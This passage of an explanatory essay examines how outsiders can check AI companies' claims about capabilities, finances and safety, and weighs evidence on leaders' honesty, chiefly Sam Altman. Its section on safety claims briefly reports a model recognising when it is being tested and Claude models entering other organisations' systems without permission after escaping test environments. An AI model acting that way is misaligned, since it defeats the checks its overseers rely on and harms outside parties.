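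Knowing that a company failed makes its warning signs look far more obvious than they were, an effect called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in 1975 by giving people a description of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average. He told others that the British had won and asked what chance they would have given without knowing. Their average answer was 57%.

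Without hindsight, the comment is much less convincing. The board and the vague patents were real but weak signs. The lack of regulatory clearance was weaker still, because regulators had long allowed laboratories to use their own tests without it. The accusation of theft missed the actual problem, which was that the technology didn't work. The author may have had inside knowledge, but a reader in 2013 had no way to tell.

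Three years later a former Moderna scientist, also anonymous, told Garde that the company was "a case of the emperor's new clothes". The scientist thought Moderna was really an investment firm that might, with luck, also develop a drug. The scientist was a better source than medman77, because a reporter had spoken to the scientist and knew their identity. The scientist was wrong about the technology, and few people remember the remark.

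We remember medman77's anonymous comment dismissing Theranos because the company turned out to be a fraud. Nobody looks for similar comments about companies that went on to do well, so we can't tell how often such comments are right. People make the same mistake when they draw up a list of warning signs by studying only failures. Someone who reads about twenty frauds and finds secrecy in fifteen has learned that 75% of those frauds were secretive. To calculate a likelihood ratio, they would also need to know what share of honest companies are secretive, which is harder to learn because far fewer books are written about honest companies.

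While Theranos was still in business, the NESS (2016), a sceptics' society, warned that people easily fit a cautionary tale to a story they already believe. For instance, doctors saw in Theranos what happens when programmers meddle in medicine, and critics of venture capital saw greedy investors. To test whether a warning sign predicts fraud, someone would have to record which companies show it now and which don't, then count the frauds in both groups several years later.

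## Which claims by AI developers outsiders can check

Warning signs are only indirect evidence, so outsiders should test a company's claims when they can. AI developers make claims about what their systems can do, about the systems' risks or the precautions against them, and about their own finances. Outsiders can test many capability claims in an afternoon, but they usually need the developer's help to check a safety claim and published accounts to check a financial claim.

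### Trying a released model

AI developers sell access to their models, the trained programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A programmer who doubts that a model can repair faulty software can pay a few dollars to have it try, then see whether the repaired version runs. Theranos's customers couldn't tell whether a cholesterol result was right by looking at the printout. An AI developer also couldn't easily have people do the work in secret, as prosecutors say the shopping app Nate did, because a chatbot writes a page in seconds for millions of users at once.

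Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough computing power can run the model on their own machines. The developer then cannot swap in a different model, the way Theranos swapped in a different machine for its visitors.

Outsiders can check a developer's result without trusting the developer if a computer can verify it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People only have to confirm that the final statement is the right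 one and that the proof adds no assumptions. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that outside computer checks also confirmed it.

Outsiders can check the proof, but it does not show how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). To judge what Claude could have done alone, outsiders have to rely on the word of someone who works for Anthropic.

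### Benchmark scores and unreleased models

Developers often support their capability claims with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A score is a fair guide only if the developer tested the model it is releasing and the answers were not in that model's training data.

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, though not prominently. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the model on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that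 the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit".

Meta's claim was true but misleading, like the founder's remark about BMW. It misled people for less than a week because outsiders had the released model and could compare the claim with it.

OpenAI's score on FrontierMath took longer to check. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, which keeps most of them private so that models cannot learn the answers. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed at the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025, after complaints that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had promised verbally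 not to train on them.

A verbal promise is weaker protection than keeping the answers from the company, though none of this shows that OpenAI cheated. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10% in Epoch's own test. The lower score doesn't prove cheating either, because the released model was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power per problem, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

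Outsiders could not check the 25% figure during those four months. They have the same problem whenever a developer describes a model it has not released. The developer may be withholding the model because it is dangerous, which is a good reason, but a developer that was exaggerating could give the same reason. A developer could still let an independent tester use the model under a confidentiality agreement, or publish results that anyone can check, such as proofs.

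### Circular financing

Financial claims are harder for outsiders to test than claims about a product they can try. In AI, people worry most about claims involving circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products.

If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends $9 billion of it on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $9 billion of sales and owns part of the developer. This may be an excellent investment if the developer prospers, but if it fails, the chip maker has in effect paid for its own sales. The chips and the revenue are real, but an investor who sees only the sales figure will overestimate how much customers would buy without the chip maker's money.

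In September 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Tunguz (2025), in *Circular Financing*, compared this with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when the equipment maker Lucent financed its own customers, many of which went bankrupt and could not repay. The plan never went ahead in its announced form, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion as part of a larger funding round. Outsiders could have learned that the $100 billion was not settled from Nvidia's quarterly report of November 2025, which warned that the two companies might never sign a final agreement.

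### Nvidia's memo about Enron

That same month a little-known newsletter writer accused Nvidia of running a circular financing scheme and compared it with Enron. Nvidia responded in a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*. It also used the memo to answer criticism of its share buybacks and stock-based pay from Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis.

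Nvidia wrote that, unlike Enron, it "does not use Special Purpose Entities to hide debt and inflate revenue", Stocktwits reported. It said it had guaranteed only one other company's obligation. The most it could lose on that guarantee was $860 million, with $470 million held in escrow to cover part of it, according to a passage quoted in *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, a critical commentary from Where's Your Ed At. The remaining $390 million is small for a company that had just reported $57 billion in quarterly revenue. Nvidia had also disclosed the guarantee in the notes to its accounts, whereas Enron's shareholders could not have read about the deposit that protected Barclays in the Chewco deal.

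Nvidia responded to theuproar over circular financing by saying that its investments were a small fraction of its revenue and that AI start-ups raised most of their money elsewhere, according to The American Bazaar. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Nvidia is funding most of its own sales, but it is incomplete, because Nvidia's backing may make it easier for a start-up to borrow money, which it can also spend on chips.

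Jim Chanos, the short seller who bet against Enron, was not persuaded and complained that Nvidia was putting money into loss-making companies so that they would order its chips. Burry stood by his analysis but rejected the Enron comparison: "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron. It is clearly Cisco." Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*, also reported the Cisco comparison. Cisco sold real network equipment to real customers in the late 1990s, but they bought more than they needed, and its shares fell by more than 80% after the boom. Burry was warning investors about overbuilding, which can ruin them even if nobody lies.

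Burry also argued that the companies buying AI chips spread the cost over too many years. A company that spends $12 billion on chips and expects them to last six years records a cost of $2 billion a year. If they last only three, it should record $4 billion a year, and it has overstated its profits. Nvidia replied that chips it released in 2020 were still heavily used. Outsiders can check part of this, because listed companies publish the lifetimes they assume and cloud firms advertise what they charge for old chips. The price matters more than the amount of use, since an old chip may be in constant use but rent for very little.

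Another criticism concerned "neoclouds", companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. TechSpot described a theory by Elizabeth Lopatto of *The Verge* that neoclouds such as CoreWeave, in which Nvidia has invested, could serve Nvidia much as Chewco served Enron, by taking on its risks. *The Verge*'s own analysis, *Nvidia’s ‘I’m Not Enron’ memo has people asking a lot of questions*, makes a more careful complaint. It says neoclouds are separate companies with their own debts, so Nvidia's denial is true, but they still carry risks that are convenient for Nvidia to avoid. Gil Luria, a stock analyst, told *The Verge* that the practice was unhealthy but legal, and that any investor could see it.

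Luria's point seems right, and it weakens the comparison with Chewco. Chewco had almost no outside money at risk and shareholders knew nothing about it, while CoreWeave is a listed company with many outside shareholders and published accounts. Nvidia's denial that it hides debt is well supported. In the same memo, Nvidia also called its business "economically sound", but that is partly a forecast of demand for AI, which nobody can verify from the company's accounts.

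### A data centre on somebody else's balance sheet

AI companies use special-purpose entities to build data centres. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to build one in Louisiana for about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Investors lent most of the money by buying bonds, and the venture will lease the data centre to Meta. The debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet.

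After Enron's collapse, accounting standard-setters replaced the 3% test for keeping an entity off a company's books. A company must now generally consolidate such an entity if it controls the activities that matter most to the entity's results and bears a significant share of its gains or losses. Blue Owl's investors have billions of dollars at stake, whereas Chewco, an Enron partnership, had too little outside investment to pass even the 3% test.

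Jonathan Weil, who questioned the energy traders' profits in 2000, called Meta's accounting aggressive in *The Wall Street Journal* in November 2025. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to renew. If Meta leaves early, a guarantee may require it to compensate the investors for a fall in the building's value. To keep the full obligation off its books, Meta has to judge that it isn't reasonably certain to renew and that it probably won't have to pay for leaving. These judgements are hard to reconcile, although both could be defensible. Outsiders can question them because Meta described the lease and the guarantee publicly, but they can't check how long Meta privately expects to stay.

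### OpenAI's revenue

A private developer discloses much less. In late September 2026, news organisations used information that OpenAI's investors had received to report that the company's annualised revenue was about $70 billion. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, the *Financial Times* reported in October that documents shared with the company's backers put the figure at close to $50 billion.

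Annualised revenue is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, so $50 billion a year means sales of about $4.2 billion in a month. Start-ups like the measure because they grow quickly, but one good month can inflate it. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure, which the network gave as $68 billion, included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other companies, and that OpenAI used it to make comparison with Anthropic easier.

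Gross revenue counts the full value of a sale even if a partner keeps part of it. When a partner sells $100 of access to a model and passes $70 to the developer, the gross figure is $100 and the net figure is $70. Enron reported such large revenue partly because it counted the full value of the energy it traded. Either method can be honest if readers know which one was used. Whether OpenAI misled anyone therefore depends on how it described its method to investors, in documents the public hasn't seen.

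Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* that OpenAI then tried to reassure investors with a target for annualised revenue. A target is a forecast, so it can't explain why two figures for the same September differ. Audited accounts could explain the difference. OpenAI will have to publish them if it goes public, but it has put off its listing.

### What Anthropic has to disclose

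Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it listed its shares in November 2026. American law requires a company to file a registration statement before it first sells shares to the public, and Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on October 26. The filing must contain audited accounts and describe the main risks, the important contracts, and who controls the votes. The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors must sign it. If it contains a material false statement, investors can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. As a listed company, Anthropic must now also file regular reports.

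Outsiders learned from Anthropic's S-1 that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It also reported a loss of about $80 billion, because a rise in the value of its shares increased the value of notes it owed to investors. An outsider who saw only that loss might have thought Anthropic was spending its money rapidly.

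Anthropic had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, roughly six times its cash. It will need much more revenue or investment to make these payments, but they are due over years, so the commitment isn't evidence of insolvency. Mowshowitz also noted that the founders can keep control through a special class of shares. Customers and employees could previously have known about this arrangement only in outline.

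The prospectus is much less useful for judging safety. It contains 94 pages of risks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Companies write these sections to tell investors what could cost them money and to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list of dangers doesn't show how serious they are. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly and played down the danger. A few weeks before the filing, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, had estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within the decade, according to The State of AI. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (getting AI far more capable than people to do what they intend). Hubinger was giving his own estimate, and mentioning a risk briefly isn't denying it, but someone who read only the prospectus would probably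 underestimate how worried people at Anthropic are.

### Why safety claims are hardest to test

Many safety claims are predictions that something won't happen, which is hard to prove by testing. Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 times to get instructions for making a weapon from a model, and the model refuses every time. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If people made a million similar attempts, up to about 3,000 could succeed. Determined attackers may also find methods that the evaluator never tried.

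A model's good test results may also not carry over to ordinary use if it behaves well partly because it recognises the test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety tests that somebody seemed to be testing it. Inspectors of a laboratory like Theranos's can face this problem with the staff, but not with the instruments, which can't recognise an inspection.

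When developers release a model, they usually publish a report, often called a system card, that describes the tests they ran and some of the results. An outsider can repeat any test that needs only ordinary access, such as trying to talk the released model out of a refusal. Tests that the developer ran before adding safeguards are harder to repeat, and the training data is harder to check. For these, readers depend on what the developer chose to measure and report.

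Outside evaluators can see more than the public can. METR, a non-profit group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how it was trained. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk of the kinds it considered, but said this conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's answers being true.

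Arthur Andersen's dealings with Enron suggest asking who pays an evaluator and who decides what it may publish. METR has a better arrangement than Andersen had, because it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it free access to their models. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could allow for it, but they could not know what the report would have contained otherwise.

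A developer can also publish a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, the developer might argue that its model lacks the skill to sabotage the company's research and that monitoring would catch any attempt. Outsiders can challenge each step. Anthropic published an argument of this kind about sabotage in 2025. METR reviewed it and agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. Readers could follow that disagreement, although the evidence on matters such as how often monitoring works still came mostly from Anthropic.

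A company's admissions are more convincing than its reassurances, since it rarely gains by inventing its own failures. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. These reports don't show that the three companies have more accidents than their competitors, which may have had accidents they didn't disclose. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

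### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. When these developers release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

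The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This gives safety claims some of the legal force that securities law gives financial claims. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Developers pay for, write and publish these reports. They can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they have to describe what they removed and why. The incident reports go to the state, which will publish only anonymous summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them.

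### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees exposed a larger share of the frauds in the 2010 study than any other group, and an AI developer's staff can see things that no evaluator will. Sarbanes–Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The SEC also pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects to people whose tips lead to large penalties. But an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may have no fraud to report.

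California's SB 53 covers part of that gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An AI company employee who wrote to a regulator, as Tyler Shultz did at Theranos, might be protected if he worked on risk. The law does not protect talking to a journalist, so it would not cover an employee who did what Adam Rosendorff did when he talked to Carreyrou.

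The employee still bears most of the burden, because SB 53 offers no reward like the SEC's. Employees may also have agreed not to criticise the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the condition after the news site Vox reported it.

### The auditors promised by 31 December

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says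 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They set no date for the auditors to finish.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but Semafor described it as nonbinding in a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). AI companies have a mixed record on such promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang (2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies on promises made from 2023 onwards. On average, companies earned little more than half the available points, and most scored zero for protecting their models' weights from theft. A company could score zero because it had published nothing about its security, so the low scores partly reflect a lack of disclosure.

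The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, as Enron did. Avani Desai, who runs an assessment firm, pointed out that the accord leaves open who is qualified to do the work, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) explained in *Schellman CEO* that a developer could hire a firm that had helped design its safety controls, or agree on questions too narrow to cover the main risks. Her firm sells such audits, so stricter standards might bring it business, but Enron's auditor, Andersen, did review work on the Raptors that it had helped design. Wheeler (2026) also objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight.

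After Enron, Congress addressed some of these problems for financial auditors through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created a board to inspect audit firms and barred them from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. AI developers' safety auditors face no comparable inspections or ban on consulting.

Federal testers would at least not be paid by the companies whose models they test. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI oversight (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). It lets developers give national security agencies early access to their most powerful hacking-capable models, but the agencies can't block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Such agencies also have good reasons to keep much of what they find secret.

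The accord's auditors will report to the board committee, and the six companies have not promised to publish the findings. Unless the companies let their auditors publish, outsiders may learn only that an audit took place. Enron's shareholders could at least read Andersen's opinion in the annual report each year.

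## Judging the honesty of AI company leaders

Under the accord, the safety auditors' findings will go to a few directors at each company. Everyone else will still depend on what the company's leaders choose to tell them. Among those leaders, the evidence is fullest for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, because many of his colleagues testified under oath in a lawsuit.

### Ability, goodwill and integrity

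In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman divided trustworthiness into three parts. Ability means having the skills for the job. Benevolence means caring about the person who relies on you, and not just for profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable, such as telling the truth. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on security risks from trusted insiders, lists consistency as a further part, meaning that people reliably do what they say they will.

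Complaints about AI leaders often mix up ability, honesty and motives, which are separate qualities. A surgeon, for example, might be honest and kind but clumsy, or skilled and honest but mainly interested in the fee. In September 2022 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, criticized Altman's management in a memo, telling him that "constant panic" about projects and goals was causing chaos. She later raised doubts about his integrity, testifying that she had worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

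Candour with the board matters most when nobody outside the company can check. If a chief executive exaggerates how good a new model is at mathematics, thousands of users will find out within days. But suppose he tells the directors that the model passed its safety review and leaves out that the reviewers saw only an early version. The directors have no reason to ask which version was reviewed. Customers and regulators know even less, and may assume that the board is keeping watch.

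### Lies, broken promises and changed plans

Suppose the head of an AI company says in January that safety researchers will get a fifth of its computing power, but by December they have received only a fiftieth. If she never intended to give them a fifth, she lied in January. If she intended to but later decided that a new product needed the computers more, she broke a promise. If she had said only that a fifth was her current aim, the same decision would have been a change of plan.

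A broken promise can be as harmful as a lie, since researchers may have turned down other jobs because of it. But it doesn't show that she was insincere when she made it in January. To show that, outsiders would need evidence from that month, such as a budget that never included the computers.

Her behaviour in December also matters. If she tells the researchers that they won't get the computers, they can object or leave. If she lets them go on expecting a fifth, she is deceiving them, even if she was sincere in January.

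### What the OpenAI board said about Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the business. Most of the directors were independent and owned no shares in it. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job.

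When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with the board but gave no examples. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. Two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

Toner gave some examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures. OpenAI said Altman had owned the fund temporarily and had no financial interest in it. The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI expected a minor research release. The complaint about safety procedures is the most serious,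 since the directors had few other ways to learn about them, but Toner gave little detail.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was then its chief scientist and a board member, had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified under oath in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that he had used a form of disappearing email, and that he had not sent the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

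One part of the memo concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Altman told Murati that the company's lawyers had said the model did not need approval from a safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. Murati asked the top lawyer, Jason Kwon, who said he had not told Altman that. If Altman invented the legal advice, he lied about something that people outside the company could not have checked.

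But Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon about it, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Murati had given him the story and the screenshots. He also wrote that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this too, after hearing it from another executive. Altman says Y Combinator never fired him. Sutskever testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had not learned any facts that changed his view. He also called the board's process rushed and the directors inexperienced.

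Because so much of the memo came from Murati, her testimony and Sutskever's aren't two independent accounts. At the trial, Murati did speak from her own experience. When a lawyer asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always," according to Seetharaman, who covered the trial for Reuters.

### Amodei's notes and the *New Yorker* investigation

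In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*. They had Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. They described the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) credited Altman for giving the two reporters numerous interviews.

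Amodei wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". His most specific complaint, as Tech Brew summarised it, concerned a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and help it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. Amodei made this promise his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft could veto a merger with such a project.

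If Amodei's notes are right, OpenAI left a promise in its public charter that it could no longer be sure of keeping. Anyone who read the charter without knowing about the veto would have been misled, even though OpenAI meant the promise when it published the charter in 2018. The notes don't establish what Altman intended, but they are better evidence than a recollection from 2026 would be, because Amodei wrote them while he worked at OpenAI.

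In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to "superalignment", research on how to control AI far more capable than people. Farrow and Marantz reported that the superalignment team got only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be provided by 2027. People often describe this incorrectly as a fifth of all the company's computing power. Even with the 2027 deadline, closing the team after ten months still looks like breaking the promise. Calling the promise a lie would require knowing what OpenAI's leaders planned when they made it.

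### The exit agreements

Altman's account of OpenAI's old exit agreements, which barred departing employees from criticising the company, can be tested more directly. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. He said he had not known that the documents included a threat to do so, but that he should have known and was embarrassed.

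Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel those shares. Chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove he knew about this power. But if he didn't know, he had failed to notice how his company was silencing the people best placed to warn outsiders about it. OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements.

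### The case for Altman

Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that he disagreed with the witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he disputed that the board had fired him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

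Joshua Achiam, who joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and is now its chief futurist, testified that he felt Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings, according to Seetharaman. This doesn't contradict Murati, because someone who tells two people opposite things may be telling one of them the truth. But it helps balance the evidence, since Musk's lawyers had chosen which of Altman's critics the jury heard from. During Altman's cross-examination, they cited eight people, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to others. Achiam had an interest too. He told the court that his OpenAI shares were worth more than $10 million, according to Piedmont Exedra.

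Musk's lawyers also questioned Altman's investments, worth billions of dollars, in companies that do business with OpenAI. These investments are a reason to doubt that he puts OpenAI's interests first, but a conflict of interest isn't a lie if the board knows about it. Altman said he had disclosed his conflicts and generally stayed out of the decisions they affected. Bret Taylor, who has chaired the board since Altman's return, testified that Altman had been forthright about them.

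Altman was less forthcoming with the US Senate in 2023. He testified that he had no equity in OpenAI, but did not mention an indirect interest through another investment. His answer was accurate if he meant shares in his own name, but a senator trying to find out whether he stood to profit would have wanted to know about the indirect interest.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing. According to the company's summary, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had given him no chance to answer their concerns. The lawyers also found that the decision to fire him had not come from worries about product safety, the company's finances or what it told investors and customers.

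The review helps Altman on some points, since it gives no support to the popular theory that the board had discovered a dangerous invention, or to a suspicion of financial fraud. But it doesn't clear him of being less than candid. The lawyers also concluded that the directors fired him for the reason given in the board's original statement, which leaves open whether the directors were right about him.

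Taylor and Larry Summers oversaw the review, as OpenAI had announced in December 2023. Both had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back. According to Tech Brew, the review produced no written report, so outsiders have only the company's summary.

### Rivals and grievances

Several of Altman's accusers compete with him. Musk founded the AI developer xAI about a year and a half before he sued, Amodei runs Anthropic, and Sutskever and Murati have each started an AI company. Toner has no such company, but Altman wanted her off the board after she co-wrote an article that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish it, and at one point supported removing her. After Altman's dismissal, the remaining directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, under Anthropic's leadership.

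Rivalry gives people a reason to exaggerate, but it can't explain accusations they made before they were rivals. In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Altman that they did not trust his judgement in negotiations with Musk, and asked whether building human-level AI was really his main motive. Murati wrote her critical memo in 2022, while she still worked for him. Sutskever also has a strong financial reason to want OpenAI to succeed, because his stake was worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, according to Reuters.

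Sutskever later signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and explained that he was trying to save the company from destruction. Other employees may have signed for the same reason, or to protect the value of their shares, so the hundreds of signatures are weak evidence of whether they thought Altman honest. It is well established that several senior people who worked closely with him came to distrust him. Many of the specific lies they alleged are harder to establish, because the accounts are second-hand or nobody wrote down what he said.

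### What the jury decided in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning a non-profit into a money-making business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. Neither claim was for fraud. OpenAI replied that Musk had known about the plan for a for-profit arm and had wanted to control it, and that he was attacking a competitor out of "sour grapes", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

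Early in May 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the trial depended on whom the jurors believed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). The jurors didn't have to say whom they believed, because on May 18, after less than two hours, all nine decided that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they believed he had noticed the conduct he was complaining about more than three years before suing. The jury was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims.

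The jurors in Musk's suit against OpenAI answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). They did not decide whether Altman was honest, or whether he and Brockman had broken a charitable trust or enriched themselves unjustly. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's own attempts to hire OpenAI's staff should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

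Both sides made claims that the jury's verdict did not support. Musk wrote that the two men had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was when. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk has said he will appeal.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's leaders have presented the company as unusually careful, so its critics have mostly compared its conduct with its own promises. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not keep its safety measures ahead of their dangers. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not have helped anyone.

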